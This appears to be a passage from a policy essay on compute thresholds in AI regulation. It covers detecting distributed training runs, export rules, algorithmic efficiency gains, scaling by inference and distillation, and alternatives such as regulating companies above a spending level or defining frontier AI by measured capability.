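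### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips a run needs is its total compute divided by what one chip can do in the time available. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second at top speed. If it averages 30% of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs:

9.9 × 10^14 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

The table applies this to runs of four sizes. The power figures use the earlier example of 20,000 H100s drawing 25 megawatts, the costs assume $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the last column uses Epoch AI's count of 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025.

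| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 100 days | Power before cooling | Chip rental | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 0.5 megawatts | $1.4 million to $2.8 million | 0.0025% |
| 10^25 | 3,900 | 5 megawatts | $14 million to $28 million | 0.025% |
| 10^26 | 39,000 | 49 megawatts | $140 million to $280 million | 0.25% |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 490 megawatts | $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion | 2.5% |

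Halving the assumed utilisation doubles these chip counts, and doubling the assumed length of the run halves them. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the power used by about 80,000 households, which works out at one household per H100.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs 390 chips, which would fit in an ordinary data centre. Such a run was never easy to detect, so spreading the chips across several sites does little more to hide it.

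Spreading out the chips for a 10^27 FLOP training run doesn't hide them. If a company divided them equally among ten sites, each site would still have 39,000 chips and draw about 49 megawatts. A more scattered run would also need more chips in total, because low-communication training becomes less efficient as workers are added. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a run with 10,000 workers needs six times as much compute. That would require 2.3 million H100s, or 15% of the world's stock in late 2025.

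Dispersal therefore matters most for runs between these sizes, particularly from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A data centre's owner could hardly overlook a customer large enough to do such a run on one site, but if the run were spread over several providers, it might look like ordinary business to each of them. GovAI's figure of "tens of thousands" of chips is about right for the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, but too high for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

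### Why the largest runs would remain visible

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two compute governance researchers, told the publication Transformer in 2025 that fears about dispersed training were overstated. Research suggested that only around a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity across all their sites for a frontier run. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips were installed. Companies that rent out computing also record their customers' usage and network traffic, so they know which customers are using a lot of computing.

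Heim and Pilz also thought a secret network of large sites was unlikely, because chips and suitable locations are scarce, each site would still be too big to hide, and connecting the sites would require major fibre-optic construction. Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies, according to the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel.

The point about fibre has weakened since then, though the points about chips, power and ownership still hold. Google has used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model across four American regions over fairly modest links, with little loss of speed. If this also works for much larger models, companies won't need special cables, so inspectors can't use them as a clue.

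Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might make runs harder to track, because it requires less communication between chips. Cursor has since generated rollouts for Composer 2 on clusters in the United States and Europe. But reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. If chips run at 10% of their top speed, a run needs three times as many as the table gives for the same FLOP. Authorities would learn less from looking at any one site and more from tracking how many chips a company controls.

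Kryś and colleagues set out the case for concern, but they also argue that compute remains important. Low-communication training changes where the compute can be located, but "does not imply that less of it is needed". They expect the largest companies to adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent, and to keep their lead by having more chips. Export controls on chips therefore remain relevant.

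They suggest that these controls could focus more on the networking equipment inside servers and on the speed of chips' memory. Low-communication methods reduce the traffic between distant sites, but chips working on the same copy of a model still have to exchange data quickly. Fast memory is also expensive and often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

None of this helps much with smaller runs. Epoch AI points out that if a government relies on finding large data centres to enforce its rules, training over the internet limits which models it can regulate. Based on Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, that limit was about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and Epoch AI expects internet runs to keep growing.

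### Sharing information between providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role of companies that rent out compute, considers a training run that uses only one provider relatively easy to detect, because that provider can see activity at all its sites. When a run uses several providers, each sees only its own part. They would have to compare records, which raises concerns about customers' privacy and about competitors sharing commercial information. The paper recommends a technical system that would let providers compare records securely.

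It also argues that a developer would struggle to find more than ten providers with enough capacity, and would find it harder still to use them all unnoticed. This is persuasive for the largest runs, since few companies can rent tens of thousands of chips to one customer, but less so at the EU's threshold, where the whole run needs only about 3,900 chips.

In 2025, Kryś and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about detecting divided training runs. They thought providers might detect one from the amount of data a group of machines exchanges and the addresses it communicates with, but that this would be hard unless providers shared information. They also thought that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly, and that developers could probably obscure some of the signals.

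Seferis and Fist (2026) are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They derived a detection method from what cloud providers can realistically observe, and analysed how it would perform against developers trying to avoid it. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement", though they discuss future changes in AI workloads that could make the method fail. Providers would still have to build the system and agree to use it.

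### An American rule that adds up linked data centres

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department adopted a rule that partly addresses Ball's objection. It is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting advanced American chips that they cannot buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give one of these companies access to more than a set amount of computing power.

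The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 counts as 990 × 16, or 15,840, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Under the assumptions in the table, that many H100s could perform about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days and would need about 17 months to reach 10^25.

The rule counts a customer's capacity across "linked data centers", so splitting it between connected sites doesn't lower the total. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), linked sites include those that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. The rule applies whether or not the customer is training a model. Computing used exclusively for certain commercial recommender systems can be exempt, but the company has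 to file with the Commerce Department to use the exemption.

Suppliers are expected to keep records of how each foreign data centre checks its customers. According to Katten, if a data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is legally presumed to know of a prohibited use. This gives data centres a reason to identify customers even when nobody suspects a large run.

The rule is limited as a form of AI oversight because it covers only companies that are based in the restricted countries or have a parent company there. An American or European developer without such a parent could rent any amount of compute without triggering it. The rule also applies only if the supplier knows about the restricted use, which again raises the problem of gathering information from several providers.

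Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously said its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. The agency had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed them. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Congress may still act, as *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push for stricter chip controls.

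### Companies and networks that don't hide

Training across several sites does little to hide a run by a company that cooperates with regulators, because its chip orders, building permits and electricity contracts are still in its own name. The main difficulty is verifying the company's reports, because an inspector would have to visit several sites and check that their records are consistent. If the sites are in different countries, no single government could inspect them all. Stopping the run is simple, because the company coordinates the training and authorities can order it to stop.

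An open network that publishes its run is easy to detect. The Covenant-72B run recorded participants' identities on a blockchain, and Pluralis showed its run on a public dashboard. It is less clear whether anyone could stop such a run.

Authorities probably could have stopped the distributed training runs done so far. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of its model, so training couldn't continue without the company. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to choose the contributions in each round, so an order to the validator's operator would at least have interrupted the run.

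Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about a fully peer-to-peer network, in which the participants' machines coordinate directly with one another. If one machine fails, the others reorganise and carry on. This makes training more reliable, but it also means authorities can't stop the run by shutting down one participant.

Authorities would then have to act against many participants separately, which would be slow but might still work against a large run. Covenant-72B's participants needed expensive servers, and many probably rented them from companies that an authority could contact. They also took part partly for the payments, so blocking those might persuade some to leave. A network of home computers run by committed volunteers would be much harder to stop, but it would have trouble assembling enough compute for a frontier model.

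### Covert runs

A covert developer is the hardest to detect and stop because it neither reports its run nor obeys orders. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training could allow frontier-scale runs without large data centres, and that rules therefore have to be designed to detect distributed training. The paper comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty that would ban large training runs.

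MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes several countermeasures. When the treaty began, governments would locate and track nearly all existing AI chips, leaving few for a secret project. The treaty would reward and protect researchers who reported violations. A large secret network would need many technicians to install and maintain its machines, and any of them could report it. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites. Rahman adds forensic accounting, which means searching a company's financial records for unexplained spending.

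The treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI has now added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. A machine needs memory to hold its part of a model, so this restricts what an unregistered site can train even if its chips are fairly slow. MIRI estimates that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. These figures are uncertain because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs.

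MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a project secret if all these measures were in place. That may be right, but the measures would require close cooperation between the United States and China, and the treaty is only a draft. The registration limit of sixteen H100s is also very low. That many chips fill only two standard eight-chip servers, and Ball says many universities have up to a few hundred GPUs, so even small research groups might have to register.

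A current investigation gives some idea of how authorities track chips without a treaty. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese companies, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. American agents and Singaporean police also checked Megaspeed's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

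The case concerns the location of chips, not a secret training run, and the allegations are unproven. It shows that a large buyer leaves records that investigators can follow. But the investigation was still open in November 2026, about two years after it began, while a training run might take only 100 days. Authorities would need to know where the chips were before the run started.

### Post-training too small to detect

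Authorities could never detect most small post-training jobs. The s1 project used 16 H100s for 26 minutes, and a data centre running such a job would look no different from outside. Even a job of 10^23 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for fine-tuning, would need only about 39 H100s for 100 days. Low-communication training doesn't make these jobs harder to detect, because they already fit on one site.

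The company that owns the machines may be able to see what a model is being trained on. A customer who fine-tunes a model through Tinker, for example, has to send the training data to Thinking Machines, which could notice dangerous material. If a group downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own chips, no hosting company sees the data.

An authority that can track large pretraining runs through chips and customers could probably also track large post-training runs. By the earlier estimate, Cursor used about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP of its own compute for Composer 2.5. At 30% of top speed, that would take about 13,000 H100s for 100 days, more than three times as many as a pretraining run at the EU's threshold would need in the same time.

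### Stopping a run and recalling a model

Stopping a run prevents further training, but it doesn't necessarily remove the model. Each Covenant-72B participant held a complete copy, so if an authority had halted the run halfway, dozens of participants could have kept the unfinished model. In the Pluralis run, each outside machine held only one stage of the model, so stopping the run would have left outsiders with pieces that none of them could use alone.

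Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no authority can recall every copy, though the European Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU. Kryś and colleagues argue that an open release doesn't give everyone the same capabilities, because serving a large model to many users takes specialised chips, usually in data centres. An authority could order those data centres to stop running the model.

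This would do less to stop someone who needs only one copy of a model, since a 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. Kryś and colleagues also warn that peer-to-peer networks might eventually run models as well as train them, in which case authorities would have no obvious company to order to stop.

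## Whether training compute still indicates capability and risk

Counting compute correctly and detecting large training runs would achieve little if compute no longer indicated which models are dangerous. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer from the AI company Cohere, argues that the connection is already weak, because better data, new designs and later tuning can improve a model without much more training compute. The primer draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who headed Cohere's research lab. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, she called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

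Cohere points out that Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) outperforms Falcon (180 billion), and that its own Aya 23 (8 billion) outperforms BLOOM (176 billion). But these comparisons use parameter counts rather than training compute, and the larger model in each pair is older. They are therefore better evidence that training methods improve over time than that compute makes little difference at any one time.

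### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers measure this improvement by how much less compute a model needs each year to reach the same performance. The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

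Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6 times per year. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, then related the score to compute:

C = k log F + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how strongly the score responds to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained several sizes with the same recipe, so differences in score should come from compute. The average k was 0.168 and Δb was 0.297:

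exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k. Using only Llama 2 gives a gain of 4 times per year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20 times. The full range is 1 to 50 times per year, where 1 means no progress. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, so their estimate excludes most of the savings from copying a stronger model.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, and estimates a rate of 3.5 times per year. This rate includes gains from post-training, but the estimate of how performance responds to compute comes from only two model families.

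Gains of 3 and 6 times per year are therefore reasonable working values, though neither is well established. The table applies them to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The costs are calculated from Heim and Koessler's starting figure of $7 million, assuming that compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, a rate they cite for AI chips.

| Years later | Compute needed at 3 times per year | Cost | Compute needed at 6 times per year | Cost |
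|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $1.7 million | 1.7 × 10^24 | $840,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $400,000 | 2.8 × 10^23 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $96,000 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $12,000 |

At either rate, a network with as much compute as Covenant-72B used could match the original model within three years.

Covenant-72B's results suggest this is too simple. The model matched LLaMA-2-70B's MMLU score about two and a half years later with a little over half the compute, but a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would have cut that to about a sixteenth. The comparison is rough, partly because training over the internet wastes some compute, but the gap is large enough to show that a group doesn't automatically get the average gain.

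### Who benefits from better algorithms

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, suggest one reason the average can mislead. They looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. When they trained small models with and without recent improvements, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

Most of the rest seems to come from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of language model, to transformers, the type now generally used. The benefit grows with scale. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times more efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times more efficient at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 compute budgets of about 10^22 FLOP, add other improvements, and account for a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times per year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain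 might be only 20 times.

On this account, progress comes in bursts. The switch to transformers, which began in 2017, accounts for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale), so the average rate over the whole period may be too high for years without a comparable invention. That would fit the comparison between LLaMA-2-70B and Covenant-72B, which are both transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this and considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only developers with enough compute to exploit it. If this is right, a compute threshold would stay informative for longer than the table suggests.

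There are two reasons for caution. First, the transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the results for 2023 budgets are a long extrapolation, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found this kind of scale effect negligible. Second, INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the level where Gundlach and colleagues estimate large gains. Their argument applies to someone training a tiny model, but not clearly to a company or network that can spend a million dollars.

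### Fixed and moving thresholds

Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that as compute gets cheaper, a law with a fixed compute threshold will cover more and more companies, including small ones. But if lawmakers raise the threshold to spare them, he argues, the law will miss models that reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. He notes, for example, that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks about 18 months after its release. A model of that size would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so such models will normally stay far below it.

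The number of covered models is likely to grow quickly. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above that level by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10^26 FLOP.

But the additional models could still be dangerous. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would match one trained with 8 × 10^26 in 2024. If a given level of ability is dangerous whenever it appears, the law should cover all 165 models. If the danger depends on how well society has prepared, abilities that caused concern in 2024 may be manageable by 2028, and the threshold can rise. Ball's dilemma is therefore partly a disagreement about risk, which better measurements of compute can't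 settle.

Heim and Koessler list better algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold. Their reasons to raise it are evidence that the covered models pose little risk and the growing burden on small developers and the regulator.

Lowering a threshold to follow a fixed level of ability would be difficult. After three years, the EU's threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP at one rate in the table and 4.6 × 10^22 at the other, and a regulator wouldn't know which was right. The lower threshold would cover INTELLECT-1, which did only a little better than guessing on MMLU. Efficiency gains reduce the compute that the best developers need, but less skilled developers can still use that much and produce a weak model.

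### Computing longer when the model is used

A model can also perform better if it computes for longer when someone uses it, either by reasoning at greater length or by trying a problem many times and selecting the best answer. Running a trained model is called inference, and legal thresholds don't count the computation used in inference for users.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could undermine thresholds altogether. He gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

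effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × additional inference compute

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute would perform roughly as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. Its actual training compute would still be only a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Using ten thousand times as much compute per answer is expensive for a popular product but cheap for a few important questions. A 1,000-token answer from the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. Ten thousand times as much is 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take one H100 between five and six hours at 10% of its top speed and cost $8 to $17. A million such answers would cost at least $8 million, but someone looking for a flaw in one piece of software may need only a few.

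However, extra inference eventually stops helping. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most abilities, 100 to 1,000 times more inference can replace about 100 times more training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and programming, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. Ord's example is therefore plausible for programming but probably too optimistic for most other tasks.

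Ord expects developers to keep raising these limits, and notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. But o3 could use that much because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length. An older model given as much inference compute might waste most of it. The additional training counts towards a threshold in the EU, though the amount may be small.

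High inference costs might limit the problem. Ord argued in a separate post that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to reason for longer, so users pay for the improvement each time they use the model. He based this partly on two OpenAI charts. In these, 100 times more inference raised a model's mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the improvement from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

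Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that developers have probably improved their methods since. It also argued that high inference costs are temporary. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

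The reply concerns the economics of AI, but the fall in costs it describes makes the problem for thresholds worse. If costs fall that fast, then in about four to six years a result that takes 10,000 times the usual inference today will cost what an ordinary answer costs now. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because very small models may never have strong general abilities.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra inference into training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of 10^11, and they count it as a 10^26 model. (They call the increase three orders of magnitude, though it is four. The result still fits their estimate for general abilities, which level off at a gain of about 100 times.)

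The main difficulty is that users can decide how much inference to use. The same downloaded model could be below the threshold on one person's computer and above it on another's, and its developer wouldn't know. Ord objects that such a rule would regulate how people use a model instead of the model itself. He suggests a lower training threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but acknowledges that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

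### Ability that someone else paid for

Fine-tuning and distillation let a developer build on another developer's training. For fine-tuning, a law can add the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train the original, but it has to set how large a modification must be to count.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They start from the smallest improvement that a developer could reliably detect, which they put at a 2% reduction in loss. In the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute has to grow by a factor of:

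0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to 15%. The EU uses one third. The proposal would also add successive modifications together, so two companies could no longer avoid the rule by each adding 30%.

Loss measures general ability, though, and a small amount of fine-tuning can change a particular skill much more than it changes loss. The s1 project nearly doubled its model's score on a mathematics competition with about a millionth of the base model's compute. Any percentage threshold low enough to cover s1 would also cover almost every other fine-tuned model.

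Distillation is harder to handle because the teacher's training compute doesn't appear in the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to ten times, based on cases such as Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4. They also present evidence of a smaller reduction, in which the best distilled models use 60% less compute than ordinary models of the same quality.

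They propose two fixes. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model exceeds the compute threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. Both rules would also cover many models that aren't dangerous. If the Gemini model that wrote s1's thousand examples exceeded the threshold, the first rule would put a university project with a $20 training run under the same duties as Google. The lower threshold would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU, and s1 would exceed that too if the compute used to train its base model were counted. Lawmakers would need to exempt small amounts of distillation and define what counts as small.

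Pistillo and Villalobos also consider model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute. Even a 76% saving cuts compute by only about a factor of four, so expansion is a much smaller problem than inference or distillation.

Epoch AI notes that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem to be less reliable in other situations, so their scores may overstate their abilities. But a distilled model can be dangerous in one field without matching its teacher model in everything.

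### Small modifications and open models

Fine-tuning can weaken an open model's safeguards using far less compute than any legal threshold. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has to consider how others could modify it, as well as how it behaves when released.

Before releasing its gpt-oss open models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate their worst-case risks by making versions that were as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that these versions performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. They may have slightly extended what open models could do in biology. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing the models.

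This is a better test of an open model than checking whether it refuses dangerous requests. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the result depends on what else was available at the time. It doesn't show that later, stronger open models are equally safe to release.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The models resisted relearning the material through up to 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt or let them search for it.

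Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP (by the 6ND formula), around a millionth of the EU's threshold. The filtering therefore makes misuse harder for people with few resources, but the test doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking, because much of the knowledge needed for hacking is also useful for ordinary programming.

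Two models can therefore have the same training compute and pose quite different risks, depending on what their developers left out of the data. Some specialised models are also risky despite using very little compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* mentions a drug-discovery model that researchers redirected towards toxic molecules, and concludes that in some fields the compute needed may be too low for any threshold to be practical. President Biden's revoked order tried to address this with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

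### Why large developers meet new dangers first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a reason to keep watching large training runs even as small ones improve. It distinguishes two effects of getting more from each dollar of compute. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys better results for everyone, including the developers who spend the most.

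Suppose one developer can train a model with 10^27 FLOP and another with 10^25. If algorithms become three times more efficient, the first can do what used to take 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the second what used to take 3 × 10^25, so the first is still ahead by a factor of 100. A dangerous ability that depends on high performance will therefore probably appear first in the larger developer's model. If efficiency triples each year, the smaller developer would need 4.2 years to match the model that the larger one could train at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, it would need 2.6 years.

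Pilz and colleagues argue that governments and large developers should use this interval to prepare. For example, a developer whose model can find software flaws could help others fix them before weaker models can find them. This may not work in fields such as biology, where attack could be much easier than defence. A lead also matters less once performance approaches a ceiling, because the leaders have little room to improve and others catch up.

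The interval is much shorter when developers release their models, because others can then skip the cost of training, as Pilz and colleagues note. Open models were only about four months behind closed ones in early 2026, so a government loses most of the time it would have if everyone trained from scratch.

Still, somebody has to train that open model and the teacher model from which others distil. If those training runs are large, a compute threshold can alert a regulator to them before the ability spreads. The argument is weaker for a specialised model that needs little compute, or for an ability discovered in an existing model by running it for longer.

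### Filters and thresholds used alone

Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that she had overlooked how regulators use thresholds. In their view, the less accurately a measure tracks risk, the lighter the duties attached to it should be. They would let a compute threshold trigger notification, testing, and some temporary precautions that a developer could drop if testing showed them to be unnecessary. They compare this with environmental regulation in the United States, where officials carry out a full risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration.

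*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar distinction between rules that prevent companies from deploying certain models and rules that only require registration. The first kind needs a careful comparison of benefits and drawbacks, while the second can do less harm because its main drawback is unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

Using a compute threshold to trigger closer examination is a good answer to the complaint that a fixed threshold covers harmless models. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, because they don't trigger an examination. The table shows how each objection affects this kind of threshold and one that alone determines what a developer may do.

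| Objection | Threshold as a first filter | Threshold used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models exceed the threshold | Some unnecessary testing and paperwork | Harmless models stay restricted |
| Efficient models reach dangerous abilities below it | Missed | Missed |
| Longer inference makes a model stronger | Testers can allow for this above the threshold, but models below it are missed | Missed below the threshold |
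| A student inherits ability through distillation | Missed if the student's own total is low, though the teacher may be covered | Missed if the student's own total is low |
| Someone weakens an open model's safeguards | Testers can consider this before release if the original is covered | No examination of what the model could become |

Good testing can therefore address several objections for models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators apply fine-tuning and other enhancements to find out the most a model can do. Testing only the released version under ordinary conditions would miss much of the risk from inference and modification.

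For models below the threshold, Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model. Algorithms improve gradually, so regulators have time to adjust. This was a strong argument in 2024 for models trained from scratch. Distillation and longer inference weaken it, because developers can now use them to recover much of the ability lost by training with less compute. The European Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below its threshold, but only after someone notices the model.

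MIRI's draft treaty depends much more heavily on how fast algorithms improve, because it would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP without any test of whether a particular model was dangerous. If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, a run at that limit three years into the treaty would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. At 6 times per year, the figure would be 2.2 × 10^26. The treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, or stop algorithms from improving, to hold AI at the same level.

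## What oversight could rest on besides training compute

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to oversee AI in use, treats compute thresholds as a useful first screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training. Some proposals base duties on a company's size, a model's measured abilities or its release. Others rely on the businesses that rent out computing power, or on the chips themselves. There is also a case for accepting that capable models will spread and preparing for the harm they could do.

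### Duties on large companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate the companies that develop the strongest AI instead of individual models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. (Ball is the same Dean Ball who criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional.)

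They argue that much of the risk lies outside any single model. A company may guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or it may run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. A rule for companies would also avoid many arguments about counting, such as whether a failed run belongs in the total or when an updated model becomes a new one. The company would report regularly on any major new abilities it had found in its systems.

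Ball and Ramakrishnan do not settle what duties companies would have. The options range from only requiring companies to disclose their riskiest activities to supervising them much like nuclear power plants.

A $1 billion trigger would easily cover OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. It would probably miss MiniMax and Z.ai, which spent about $141 million and $216 million on compute in the periods that Denain and Wu studied. Cursor is borderline. If its whole research programme cost four to ten times as much as the chip time for Composer 2.5, it spent between $230 million and $1.15 billion. Now that SpaceX owns Cursor, a rule that counts affiliates' spending together would be more likely to cover it.

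A company could try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that with so few frontier companies, evasion would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to models well behind the frontier, and say of regulating those models that "we do not have any very good answer".

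The proposal's main advantage is that it would put little burden on everyone else, because a university or startup would never come near the limit. No law described so far is triggered by spending alone, although the three American state laws combine a revenue condition with a compute threshold. The US executive branch is also considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. This industry body's rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal its decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court.

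### Thresholds based on measured ability

Another option is to regulate models according to what they can do. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, write a legal definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. A bipartisan draft of a federal AI law instead uses the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

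*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes counting a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, so the standard rises as the technology improves. This definition would include the strongest open models, which were about four months behind in early 2026, however little compute their developers had used. It would exclude Covenant-72B, which only matched models from 2023. It might also miss a specialised model such as Composer 2.5, which came close to the frontier in programming, because the tests would cover many other skills.

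A moving definition also releases each model from the rules after a year or so, even though the model is no weaker. This makes sense if society has adapted by then, but less so for an ability such as helping to design a biological weapon, which may be just as dangerous after better models appear.

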